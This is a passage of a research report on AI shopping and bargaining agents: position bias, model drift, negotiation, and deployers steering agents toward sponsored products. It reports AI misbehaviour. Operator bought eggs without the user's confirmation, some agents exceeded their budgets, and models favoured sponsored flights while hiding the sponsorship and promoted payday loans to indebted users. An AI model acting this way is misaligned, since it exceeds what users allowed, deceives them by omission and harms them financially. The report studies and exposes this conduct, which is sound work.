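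The effect can be large. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held long conversations with ChatGPT models in which a simulated user had delusions or believed in conspiracies. An earlier project had found in August 2025 that the API version of ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery, as helpful behaviour, such as disagreement. When the team repeated the test in October with the same 14 opening messages, helpful behaviour outweighed harmful behaviour by a similar factor. GPT-4o's results barely changed between the two tests, so a difference in method is unlikely to explain the reversal. Users can at least tell from the name the team used, "gpt-5-chat-latest", that the model may change.

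The team also found that GPT-4o behaved harmfully almost twice as much through the API as in the ChatGPT app, even though OpenAI offers that API version for evaluating the app's behaviour. The team had only 14 conversations for each combination of model and interface, but the result suggests that tests of the model alone may be a poor guide to how a consumer product behaves.

Model names that include a date are supposed to prevent such surprises. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) sent OpenAI's models the same request thousands of times over two months and recorded the code OpenAI used to identify the configuration behind each answer. For each of four dated names, they received between 37 and 163 different codes. Many of these may reflect harmless changes, such as different hardware, and OpenAI doesn't document exactly what the code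 means, so the codes don't prove that the models changed. But a customer also can't use them to confirm that the system is still the one she tested.

### Changing one thing at a time

The most direct way to test whether training caused a behaviour is to train the model again with one thing changed. Betley and colleagues did this by replacing the insecure code in the training data with secure code, and the broad misbehaviour disappeared.

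Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, used the same approach for grammar. They trained one model on ordinary text and another on the same text without any sentence containing a certain pattern, such as "not … anymore". The first model preferred correct sentences like "I'm not playing anymore" to incorrect ones like "I'm playing anymore" 86% of the time. The second did so 54% of the time, which is close to guessing.

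But removing data can have side effects. When the researchers removed sentences about Warsaw, the model could get better at naming Prague as the Czech capital, because Warsaw no longer competed as an answer. Retraining also takes a lot of computing. Even with small models, the retraining checks in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) took about 5,700 hours on graphics processors. No developer could afford to retrain a leading model every time it had a suspicion.

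Varying a model's instructions is much cheaper than varying the model itself. In April 2026, Anthropic told Claude Code to keep its final answers to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more, and to write at most 25 words between tool calls. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. After complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did, using a wider range of tests. One of these tests showed that the new instruction had lowered the scores of both Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 by about 3%.

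Such a small effect is easy to miss. If a success rate falls from 80% to 77% and the runs are independent, a tester needs about 1,500 runs of each version before the drop is twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance. Causes can also combine. The length limit caused harm together with other changes to the prompt, so testing that line alone might have found nothing.

*CARE* (2026) describes how developers can apply this method to a customer-service agent already in use. They replay a failed case several times, changing only the model, the instructions or the tools each time, to see which change prevents the failure. If they can't isolate the cause, they record it as unknown. This is sensible, because a team that blames the model by default will retrain it to make up for a fault in a tool.

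### Tracing behaviour to training examples

*Influence functions* are a way to estimate what retraining would show without doing it. They estimate how much the loss on one output would change if a particular example had been missing from the training data. The basic formula is

$$\mathcal{I}(z,z') = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta^*,z')^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta^*,z)$$

Here $z$ is the training example, $z'$ is the output to explain, and $\theta^*$ are the trained parameters. The gradient $\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}$ measures how the loss responds to a small change in each parameter. The Hessian $H$ measures how sharply the average training loss curves around $\theta^*$. The last two factors, divided by the number of training examples, estimate how far the parameters would move without $z$. The first factor converts that movement into a change in the loss on $z'$.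 A positive result means the example helped.

The estimate can be close to the result of retraining, as it is for the model with one parameter, a price per kWh. Training on the three households gives a price of 29.86p. If the household that used 2,000 kWh is left out, the formula predicts 29.71p and retraining gives 29.68p.

The formula is much harder to apply to large models. It assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which it rarely does. With billions of parameters, $H$ is also far too big to calculate, so researchers use approximations. Even a perfect estimate of each document's influence could mislead. If 100 documents state the same exit fee, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each has little influence even though the model learned the fee from them collectively.

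Sindlinger and colleagues checked three versions of the influence method against their retrained models. They took cases that a model got right only when its training data included the relevant sentences, and measured what share of the ten examples each version ranked as most influential were such sentences. The highest share was 86%, for sentences like "There are few cars". The highest was 30% for words like "himself" and at most 35% for facts. A simple keyword search found the right sentences for "himself" every time, but did worse than the best influence method on facts.

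The test behind these figures was somewhat strict. For a fact such as Paris being the capital of France, a sentence counted only if it mentioned both names, but a model may also learn from sentences that mention only one. Many of the other examples were related to the answer in some way. The models were also tiny, but the evidence from bigger ones isn't much better. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases.

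Influence estimates are therefore useful for finding examples worth a closer look, but they are weak evidence for blaming a particular document. Different methods can also give different answers. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim.

### What an outside tester can infer

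A tester who can only send requests and read the answers can still learn a lot about what a system does. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted one flaw in each of 24 models that predict how stroke patients will fare, such as underestimating the risk for a certain group. GPT-6 Astra, which could only query the models, found the flaw in 69 of 72 attempts. However, 15% of the reported problems that the researchers could check weren't in the model. These models had only 25 inputs, so a shopping agent would be much harder to examine.

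Liu and Yang added the flaws in this experiment to the predictions after training, in a layer of software that the auditor couldn't see. So an auditor who described a flaw perfectly would still have been wrong to blame the training data.

Outsiders can also detect that a system has changed. Some APIs return token probabilities, and *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) shows that these can reveal a change as small as a single step of further training. But Abraham and Bucknall concede that they can't tell from outside whether a provider has changed the model or the software around it. None of the nine providers they examined let outsiders verify that the model in use was the one in its published safety tests, and the terms of six could restrict independent benchmarking. Such verification is technically possible, at least for stored models. The hosting company Replicate identifies each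 version by a code calculated from its contents, so testers can later confirm that a version is the one they tested.

How much an investigator can conclude depends on which parts of the system they can examine. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, imagine a financial firm whose assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider can look for poisoned training data. The firm can check its instructions, its documents and the record of what the assistant did. A regulator who sees only the assistant's answers can show that it is doing harm, but can say little with confidence about the cause.

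A test can sometimes narrow down the cause of an error. Suppose an assistant keeps recommending tariff A to households that charge a car at night and would save £120 on tariff B. Its training records may not include such households, its price list may be out of date, its training may have rewarded sales of A, or the deployer may have told it to favour A. A tester can add the correct yearly cost of both tariffs to the question. If the assistant switches to B, it probably lacked that information. If it still recommends A, missing information can't be the whole explanation, and a reward or an instruction becomes more likely.

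To tell those two apart, the tester could ask the same model through the provider's API, without the deployer's instructions. If it recommends B there, the deployer is the more likely cause. But the deployer's product may use a different version of the model, different tools or less reasoning, and the tester usually can't check.

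## How well do AI agents shop and bargain for consumers?

The tariff assistant had only two offers to compare, but a shopping agent may have to find a seller, choose among hundreds of products, agree on a price and pay. Its user can rarely tell whether a better deal was available. Researchers have therefore built mock shops, where they can move a product or change its price and see whether the agent chooses differently.

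### What shopping agents can do in late 2026

In the United States, 59% of shoppers planned to shop with some help from AI over the Black Friday weekend, according to a National Retail Federation figure in NPR's *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (2026). The figure covers any use of AI, so it doesn't show how many people let an agent buy things.

Companies have gone back and forth on letting people buy products inside AI chatbots. In September 2025, OpenAI announced Instant Checkout, which let people do this in ChatGPT. Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026) reported that by the following March, OpenAI's new shopping features focused on finding and comparing products, while the clothing company Gap was making its products available to buy inside Google's Gemini. In November 2026, Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with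 your online shopping* (2026) listed OpenAI and Meta among the companies rolling out agents that shop on a user's instructions.

It is less clear how often these agents pay without asking, but purchases with no confirmation at all seem to be the exception. An agent can ask before each payment or follow a standing instruction, such as to buy a certain pair of headphones once the price falls below £80. Chen (2026), in *Google Buy for Me Lets Gemini Auto-Purchase*, writes that Google's feature completes a purchase automatically once the user's price and brand conditions are met. But when Google announced the feature in November 2025, it said users would still confirm each purchase, so "automatically" may be an overstatement. Rallies' *Google Tests Five AI Shopping Agents but None Complete Payments Autonomously* describes a test in which ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Amazon's Alexa and Walmart's Sparky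 all needed the user's input to pay.

Agents also can't shop everywhere. In September 2026, Amazon blocked Meta's Muse agent, citing security, privacy and transparency, according to Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too. Shopify, whose software runs many smaller online shops, welcomed Muse, according to Goswami (2026), in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*. An agent can therefore find a user the lowest price only among the shops that allow it.

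### Mistakes with real purchases

In February 2025, the *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that worked through a web browser, to find the cheapest eggs he could have delivered. Operator bought him a dozen through the delivery service Instacart for $31.43, including fees and a tip, although he hadn't asked it to buy anything. OpenAI had designed Operator to get the user's confirmation before a purchase, and acknowledged that this safeguard had failed.

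Other agents of that generation had more ordinary problems. Many websites blocked them as bots, and those that got through struggled to shop accurately, according to The Information. The Verge's *My AI shopping assistants are stuck in the past* tested newer shopping features and found them useful overall, but they made mistakes and sometimes recommended older versions of a product. In Fortune's *AI shopping agents are coming no one is ready for them* (2026), Melissa Bridgeford said that ChatGPT names specific products only 9% of the time when a user asks about a type of product, such as ski gloves. She runs a company that makes competing shopping agents, so her figure needs independent support.

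A buyer may have to pay for an AI agent's mistakes. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* reported in November 2026 that banks tend to treat a wrong purchase as authorised if the customer authorised the agent, and that American Express was the only card provider offering protection.

These cases don't show how common mistakes are, because people rarely report the purchases that went well. Experiments can measure failure rates, but only for the situations they test.

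### Choices with one right answer

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) introduces a simulator called ACES. The agent sees a page of eight products in two rows of four, such as staplers, toothpastes or washing machines, taken from Amazon listings. It has to choose a good one for a typical person and explain its reasoning. The page contains everything the agent needs, so problems with browsing or payment can't explain a failure.

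The October 2025 version of the paper tested seven models released between May 2024 and June 2025. The team excluded reasoning models and turned off built-in reasoning in the others, because a longer wait would deter shoppers.

When the user named a budget, colour or brand that only one product matched, the newest models nearly always chose that product. The worst of them, Claude Sonnet 4, missed the right colour 3.8% of the time.

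In another test, the eight listings were identical except that one had a lower price or a higher rating. Nobody told the agents which feature to look at. An agent choosing at random would have failed 87.5% of the time.

| Model | Missed a 1% lower price | Missed a 10% lower price | Missed a rating 0.1 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.7% | 32.5% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 21.0% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
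| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 6.8% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.3% | 1.2% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Newer models mostly did better, but Claude Sonnet 4 missed the higher rating about four times as often as its predecessor. Some agents didn't notice the difference. Others noticed it and explained it away, for example by suggesting that the lower price was a display error.

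Missing a 1% discount on a £50 product costs a buyer only 50p, but such mistakes cost more when prices vary widely. When prices typically differed from the average by 20%, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to pick the cheapest of eight otherwise identical products 4.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 failed 0.8% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash never failed.

### How much position matters

Most shopping has no single right answer, because one product is cheaper and another has better reviews. To find out what influences these choices, the team created 500 versions of the page for each of eight types of product. They shuffled the positions, changed the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and added labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" at random. They then fitted a formula to the choices of three models:

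$$P(j)=\frac{e^{U_j}}{e^{U_1}+e^{U_2}+\dots+e^{U_8}}$$

$$U_j=\beta_{\text{row}}+\beta_{\text{column}}+\beta_{\text{label}}+\beta_{\text{price}}\ln(\text{price}_j)+\beta_{\text{rating}}\,\text{rating}_j+\beta_{\text{reviews}}\ln(\text{reviews}_j)+\theta_j$$

$P(j)$ is the probability that the model chooses product $j$, and $U_j$ measures how attractive the product is to the model. Each $\beta$ shows how much one feature raises or lowers $U_j$, and $\theta_j$ covers everything else about the product, such as its brand. With only two products, this is the formula reward models use to predict which answer a rater will prefer.

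The position coefficients are relative to the bottom right-hand corner, which counts as zero. For GPT-4.1, the top row adds 1.045 and the first column adds 1.122. The model is therefore $e^{1.045+1.122}$, or about 8.7, times as likely to choose a product at the top left as an otherwise equally attractive one at the bottom right. If all eight products were otherwise equally attractive, the top-left product would get 37% of the sales and the bottom-right product 4%, compared with 12.5% each without position bias.

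Claude Sonnet 4 preferred products in the middle of the top row. It would choose an equally attractive product 27% of the time in the second column of that row, but only 11% of the time at the top left. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a weaker preference for the top row and favored products on the right, so no single position is best for selling to all agents.

The position bias can cost the buyer money. Suppose a £6 toothpaste is at the top left and a £4 toothpaste is at the bottom right, and GPT-4.1 would choose them equally often if they had the same price and position. Its price coefficient is −1.612, so the higher price divides the odds of choosing the £6 toothpaste by 1.5^1.612, or about 1.9. The model would still choose the £6 toothpaste about 4.5 times as often as the £4 one.

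However, the formula describes choices among products that differ in many ways, and it fails badly when products are identical except for price. It implies that GPT-4.1 would choose a product 5% cheaper than seven otherwise identical ones barely more than an eighth of the time, but in the direct test the model chose it 98.7% of the time. Position probably matters most when a model has no simple way to compare the products.

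The "Overall Pick" label also raised a product's chance of being chosen, from 10% to 20% with GPT-4.1, 24% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers had assigned the label at random, so it was unrelated to quality. The agents had no way to detect this, and relying on the label may be sensible in a shop that awards it honestly. A "Sponsored" label lowered the chance slightly, to 8% or 9%.

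### Instructions and updates

Telling the agent to ignore position made no significant difference to the position bias of Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1. It weakened Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference for the top row but strengthened its preference for the third column.

Telling the agents what the shopper wanted, in this case a low price, worked much better than warning them about a bias. Under the ordinary instructions, a 10% price cut raised the odds that GPT-4.1 would choose a product by about 18%. When the instructions also told it to prioritise price, the same cut raised the odds by 165%. The advantage of the "Overall Pick" label almost vanished, though some position bias remained.

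The choices also changed when a provider updated the model. During the study, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview with the official Gemini 2.5 Flash. The preview version had a slight bias toward the bottom row (a top-row coefficient of −0.071), while the official version had a much stronger bias toward the top row (0.586). With equally attractive products, the top row's share of sales would have risen from 48% to 64%. The update mostly created a new bias, because the old one was so small. Product shares also changed a lot. For example, the Fitbit Versa's share of the fitness watches chosen fell by 25 percentage points, although the watch had not changed.

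Models from different providers bought different products. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the Fitbit Inspire 45% of the time, compared with about 25% for the other two models. All three ignored some products entirely. If many people used the same agent, a seller could lose most of its customers for reasons unrelated to the quality of its products.

Allouah and colleagues report in the abstract of their December 2025 revision that agents have improved on simple tasks with a clear best choice, but still have strong position biases that vary between providers and versions. In a poster from their project, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview also differed in the positions they preferred. Providers have since released newer models, so the exact coefficients are out of date.

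### Do agents care more about position than people do?

People also favour listings that come first, so an agent's bias may be no worse than its user's. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, compared data on human shoppers with 7,000 shopping sessions by five language models. They separated deciding which listings to inspect from choosing one to buy, two stages that ACES combines.

Agents inspected more listings than people did. Both were less likely to inspect listings further down the page, but the drop was smaller for agents. Unlike people, agents were least likely to inspect listings in the middle. Position affected which listing the models chose mainly when they reasoned little. More reasoning reduced the disadvantage of middle listings in every model that had shown it.

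This is compatible with the ACES results, because ACES shows the agent all eight products at once and so can't measure the advantage of an agent that looks further down the page. ACES also tested its models with their built-in reasoning switched off. Together, the two studies suggest that an agent set to answer quickly is more likely to buy whatever is in a favoured position. As with Claude Code, the company that runs the product may choose this setting, and its customers may not know.

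*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) introduced ABxLab, software that alters real web pages just before an agent sees them. According to the MIT Media Lab, the researchers tested 17 agents in more than 80,000 experiments and found that order, ratings, prices and psychological nudges swayed agents far more than they swayed people. Agents treated a stated preference, such as a tight budget, almost like a fixed rule.

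Wadi and Ma found a smaller position effect on which listings agents inspect, whereas ABxLab measures which products they choose, so both results can be right. Greater sensitivity is sometimes useful, since an agent that reacts strongly to prices suits a shopper who wants the lowest price. But the simple rules behind this sensitivity also make an agent easier to manipulate, because a seller who learns them can design listings to match.

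### How sellers can take advantage

Allouah and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite one product's title to attract AI buyers. They gave it the competing products and their sales, and required it to stick to the product's real features. With the new title, the product gained an average of 2.7 percentage points of market share when Claude Sonnet 4 was the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1.

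The effects varied widely around these averages. In three-quarters of the cases, the new title made no significant difference. But one mousepad gained 21.8 points with GPT-4.1 when its new title added "Large" and moved "Non-Slip" and "Waterproof" nearer the front. The same title gained it 5.3 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and an insignificant 2.0 with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Monaco and colleagues, by contrast, found that rewriting whole product pages for AI systems had almost no effect on their ranking. The seller's model in ACES had the advantage of seeing which products the buyer's model had chosen before. The agents also saw little more than a title, a picture and a few numbers, which probably made the title's wording more important.

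An agent that reads more widely also encounters text written to persuade readers. In *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly*, Alhamoud tested 19 techniques that writers use to influence readers of product comparison articles. The techniques affected how all seven models tested, including GPT-5.4, ranked products across ten categories.

Sellers can profit from an agent's biases without understanding them. In *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, Affonso (2026) simulated a shopping platform and six sellers that learned by trial and error which actions earned them the most. The platform could rank products by quality or by how much sellers paid, and sellers could rewrite their descriptions. When both the platform and the sellers learned, consumers' average benefit, measured as quality minus price, fell by 37%. When only the sellers learned and the platform ranked by quality, the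 benefit rose by about 10%, because the better sellers could afford more rewriting and the ranking still favoured good products.

The buyer in this simulation was a formula with biases based on earlier studies, including ACES, so the 37% isn't a forecast for real shops. The simulation is more useful for showing that an agent's position bias does the most harm when the platform sells the best positions.

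### Bargaining with sellers

Suppose a buyer would pay up to £100 for a used bicycle and the seller would accept as little as £60. Any price in between leaves both better off, and a good negotiator gets more of the £40 difference. If the buyer's agent settles at £90 when a better one would have settled at £75, the buyer loses £15. She probably won't notice, because she still paid less than her limit.

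In the experiments in Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), 100 agents acting for customers looked for restaurants or home-improvement firms among 300 agents acting for invented businesses, exchanged messages with them and accepted offers. The best models came close to the best possible results when the search gave them only suitable businesses, but did much worse when they had more options to sort through.

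Customer agents also tended to accept the first offer. Affonso cites the finding that replying quickly therefore gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality. Accepting the first offer can lose much of the benefit of having an agent. If three firms would charge £80, £90 and £100 for the same work and reply in random order, an agent that accepts the first offer pays £90 on average, while one that compares all three pays £80.

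In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), language models bargained over the prices of consumer products, with different models as buyers and sellers. Stronger models got better deals for their side. Some buyer agents agreed to pay more than their budgets allowed, and some seller agents accepted prices below cost. A limit set only in an agent's instructions is therefore weak protection. A payment card with a fixed limit would be safer, because the agent couldn't spend more than the card allows.

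In a 2026 Anthropic experiment called Project Deal, Claude agents bargained for 69 of the company's employees, buying and selling their belongings. Each employee had a budget of $100. The agents made 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods. Anthropic also ran versions of the market in which some people had a weaker Claude model. People with the stronger model got better deals, but those with the weaker one didn't seem to notice their disadvantage.

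The employees honoured only the deals from the version in which everyone had the strong model, so the comparison between models didn't involve actual payments. They also worked for the company that made the agents and were trading with colleagues. A professional seller would have more reason to exploit a weak agent.

Project Deal found that telling an agent to bargain aggressively made little difference to its results. Instructions mattered more in an international competition, reported in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), in which people wrote prompts for negotiating agents. Across more than 180,000 negotiations, warm agents did better overall, while dominant ones were good at claiming a larger share. The results may differ because the competitors designed and refined their prompts to win, whereas the employees in Project Deal gave their agents ordinary preferences.

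### Which faults come from training?

Training data explain some of these results fairly well. An agent that recommends last year's camera probably learned from data that predate the new one, and the experiments that changed only brand names show that agents favor familiar brands. The label effect may also come from training data, since people often describe a shop's top pick as a good choice, but ACES didn't test this.

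The training objective is a plausible cause of hasty purchases. If training rewards an agent for finishing a task, buying the eggs or accepting the first offer may count as success. This explanation is a guess until a developer tests it by retraining a model with a penalty for buying without permission or ignoring later offers. Operator's purchase may equally have come from a fault in the software that was supposed to ask for confirmation.

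Self-learning during use can't explain the ACES results, because the agents had no memory of earlier choices. In a real product, self-learning could make such faults worse, because users approve purchases without seeing the offers the agent missed. Wrong charges and refunds like those agents made on τ-bench could persist in the same way if customers didn't complain.

The position bias remains largely unexplained, though more reasoning reduces it. It persisted when Allouah and colleagues gave the agents a plain text list, so it isn't a problem with reading images. It varies between models and can change with an update, which suggests that training or the provider's software affects it, but outsiders can't tell which.

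### What mock shops cannot show

ACES, a mock shop, leaves out much of what makes shopping hard. It has no product pages, delivery charges, fake reviews or returns, and its agents can't run out of time or be blocked by the shop. An agent could therefore do well in ACES and still fail at a real checkout. It could also make a mistake in ACES that opening a product page might have prevented.

The experiments also don't include a buyer with her own needs, so Allouah and colleagues can show that GPT-4.1 tends to choose the product at the top left, but not that this product was wrong for anyone. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) points out that studies like this one don't treat a model's choice of product as a measure of how much a person benefits from it. Simulated users don't solve the problem, because they are unreliable substitutes for people.

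Placing products at random helps researchers measure an agent's bias towards certain positions, but real shops don't arrange their products at random. An agent that favours the top row may help its user if the shop puts its best-value products there, but may cost her money if the shop sells those places. To measure the actual cost, researchers would have to let agents buy from real shops for real people and compare the purchases with what those people would have chosen after a careful search.

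## Whose interests does a consumer's AI agent serve?

An agent that picks the product at the top left of a mock shop does so without anyone having paid for that choice, which may not be true of an agent in real use. Its deployer may earn a commission on one flight and nothing on another, and also controls much of what the agent sees.

An agent can be accurate, consistent and well calibrated yet still serve the company that deploys it at the user's expense. Suppose a booking site earns nothing on a £600 flight and a 10% commission on a £1,200 flight that leaves at about the same time. If its agent recommends the £1,200 flight and the traveller books it, the site earns £120 and the traveller pays £600 more. The agent may have given both prices correctly, and may make the same recommendation every time.

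### How a deployer adds an objective

The easiest way for a deployer to steer a consumer's agent is to add a sentence to the system prompt, which users normally can't see. The deployer can ask the model to favour certain airlines today and different ones tomorrow, without any training.

A deployer can also change what reaches the agent. Suppose a site lists 200 hotels but shows the agent only the ten that pay the highest commission. An agent that looks for the lowest price will find the cheapest of those ten, and nothing in the model or its instructions will look wrong. A ranking rule can hurt users even without a sponsor. Platforms often rank products by how likely people are to buy them, and *AgentRecommender* (2026) points out that this can favour products that merely look good.

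The questions an assistant asks may also affect what it recommends. If it asks a shopper about battery life but never about weight, it will tend to recommend the product with the better battery. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* tested this with simulated shoppers and a separate recommender that didn't know who the sponsor was. A mild commercial instruction to the model asking the questions changed none of 40 choices, so a deployer would probably need a blunter instruction to gain anything.

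Other companies can promote their own interests through the tools an agent uses. Many agents get information from servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) found signs of advertising on only 0.57% of the 101,363 public servers whose descriptions the researchers could read. But just 9.3% of the ads they collected carried an explicit "sponsored" label, and 42.2% had none of the five kinds of disclosure they looked for, such as the advertiser's name. Even when an ad is labelled, the model may leave out the label when it passes the ad on to the user. The researchers propose giving each ad a standard label, which the agent's software can display whatever the model writes.

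### A flight at nearly twice the price

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what models do when a deployer's interests conflict with a user's. They had 23 models act as a booking site's assistant and used the system prompt to ask each model to favour flights from certain sponsoring airlines. The model then had to recommend either a cheaper flight or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. The team ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning level and apparent wealth of the traveller. They picked the sponsors at random each time so that a model's bias for or against particular airlines wouldn't affect the results.

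Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The instruction was a suggestion, so a model could recommend the cheaper flight without disobeying. The results show what each model does when the deployer leaves the decision to the model.

In a second test, the traveller asked to book with a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so almost every time. The table gives the results of both tests for five of the models. The last two columns include only replies that mentioned the alternative, and their ranges span different levels of wealth and reasoning.

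| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight | Described the sponsored alternative more favourably | Didn't disclose the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 93–97% | 35–38% |
| Qwen3 Next | 70% | 53–77% | 61–76% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 18–51% | 81–99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 3–34% | 65–74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 0–4% | 95–100% |

The models influenced travellers through emphasis and omission, but the researchers found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers. Averaged over all models, replies that mentioned the sponsored alternative left out its sponsorship 65% of the time and concealed prices 21% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 did best in the first two columns and worst in the third, so a buyer can't assume that a model that usually recommends the cheaper flight will also disclose sponsorship.

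The models treated people differently according to their apparent wealth, which they could infer from details such as an occupation. They recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of travellers who seemed well off and 48.6% of those who seemed poor. To see what drove this, Wu and colleagues varied the traveller's wealth and the site's commission and fitted a formula:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta\,\frac{c_n-c_s}{w} + \gamma\,r\,c_s$$

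Here $p$ is the probability that the model recommends the sponsored flight, $c_s$ is that flight's price, $c_n$ is the cheaper flight's price, $w$ is the traveller's wealth and $r$ is the commission rate. A high $\beta$ means that the model takes account of how much the extra cost would hurt the traveller. An extra $700 is 35% of the wealth of someone with $2,000, but 0.35% for someone with $200,000. A high $\gamma$ means that the model favours flights that earn the site more, and $\alpha$ is its tendency to recommend the sponsored flight apart from the effects of cost and commission.

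Most models responded to the traveller's finances, but fewer responded consistently to the commission. So they were probably going along with the suggestion unless the harm to the traveller was obvious, rather than working out how to earn the site as much as possible. Even when the traveller could afford only the cheaper flight, the models recommended the sponsored one 21.4% of the time on average.

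More reasoning reduced the effect of a listing's position in Wadi and Ma's study, but it doesn't reliably reduce sponsored recommendations. It raised their rate by 17.5 percentage points for travellers who seemed well off. For those who seemed poor, the rate fell by 9 points, which was within the margin of error.

Instructing models to act only in the customer's interest reduced sponsored recommendations in most of them, though often not to zero. In GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini, the instruction increased sponsored recommendations, often to more than 90% of the time. A deployer that wants to use this instruction to protect customers would therefore have to test it on its own model.

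The most serious result concerns payday loans, which are short-term, expensive and likely to trap people in debt. A user in financial trouble asked for advice, and the system prompt instructed the model to promote payday lenders when "necessary for the user's benefit". Nine of the ten models tested recommended the lenders more than 60% of the time, although this condition gave them a good reason not to. Claude Opus 4.5 did so 0–1% of the time. Good behaviour in one kind of conflict is weak evidence of good behaviour in another. GPT-5.1 never promoted a sponsored study service to users who asked for help with a maths problem, but it was among the nine models that recommended payday lenders most of the time.

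### Repeating the experiment

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the tests on ten open models and two of the original 23, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Their first attempt gave very different results because the original paper omitted some details of the method.

Maier and colleagues limited the judge, the AI model that classifies the replies, to 64 tokens of output. A judge that reasoned first used them all before giving a verdict, so the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7% when it should have been around 65%. Some models also returned their answers in a different data field, so the software stored blank replies. Finally, the judge could read the tested model's private reasoning, which mentioned the sponsors, so it counted the sponsorship as disclosed even though the traveller would never have seen that text. This reduced the measured rate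 of undisclosed sponsorship to 3%, compared with about 96% in the original paper.

The choice of judge still affected the results after the team had fixed these problems. On the same 1,000 replies, GPT-4o classified 47% as sponsored recommendations, gpt-oss-120b 65% and GPT-4o mini 71%. The results differed even more for undisclosed sponsorship. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each found it in about a third of all replies, while gpt-oss-120b found it in only 5%. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o alone, so their percentages, especially those for disclosure, are less certain than the published margins of error suggest.

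The general pattern from the original study held. The ten open models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, ranging from 17% to 81%, and all ten recommended it more often to travellers who seemed well off. But only two of the ten recommended it more than half the time, a much smaller share than in the original study. GPT-3.5 Turbo also responded far more to wealth than to commission. Its rate of sponsored recommendations rose from 10–15% to 88–93% as the traveller's wealth rose from $500 to $200,000, but changed by no more than 7 points when the commission rose from 1% to 20%.

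The payday loan result held most clearly. The open models promoted such loans in 958 of 1,000 replies, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200. The researchers counted a reply as promotion if it contained certain words, so a warning against payday loans that used those words would also have counted. They checked only 30 replies for such mistakes, which is too few to rule out an error rate of several per cent, but errors on that scale wouldn't change the conclusion.

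Maier and colleagues then tried four short requests that a traveller could add to the question. These are the results for the ten open models:

| What the traveller adds | Sponsored flight recommended |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% |
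| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% |

When asked for a table, the two OpenAI models never recommended the sponsored flight. The same request also told them to choose by price, and this rule probably caused most of the effect, since a price rule without a table worked nearly as well. The paper's title credits the table. For GPT-4o, the price rule also worked far better than the deployer's instruction to consider only the customer, which reduced the rate of sponsored recommendations from 45% to 26%.

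Asking the agent for a neutral table of offers is worthwhile because it takes the shopper only one sentence. The request can't help with offers that the deployer has withheld. If the agent receives only the ten hotels with the highest commission, it will make a neutral table of those ten. The request is also useful only if the shopper wants the lowest price and knows there is something to compare, which may not be true of a person in debt who asks for advice.

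### Training a model to sell

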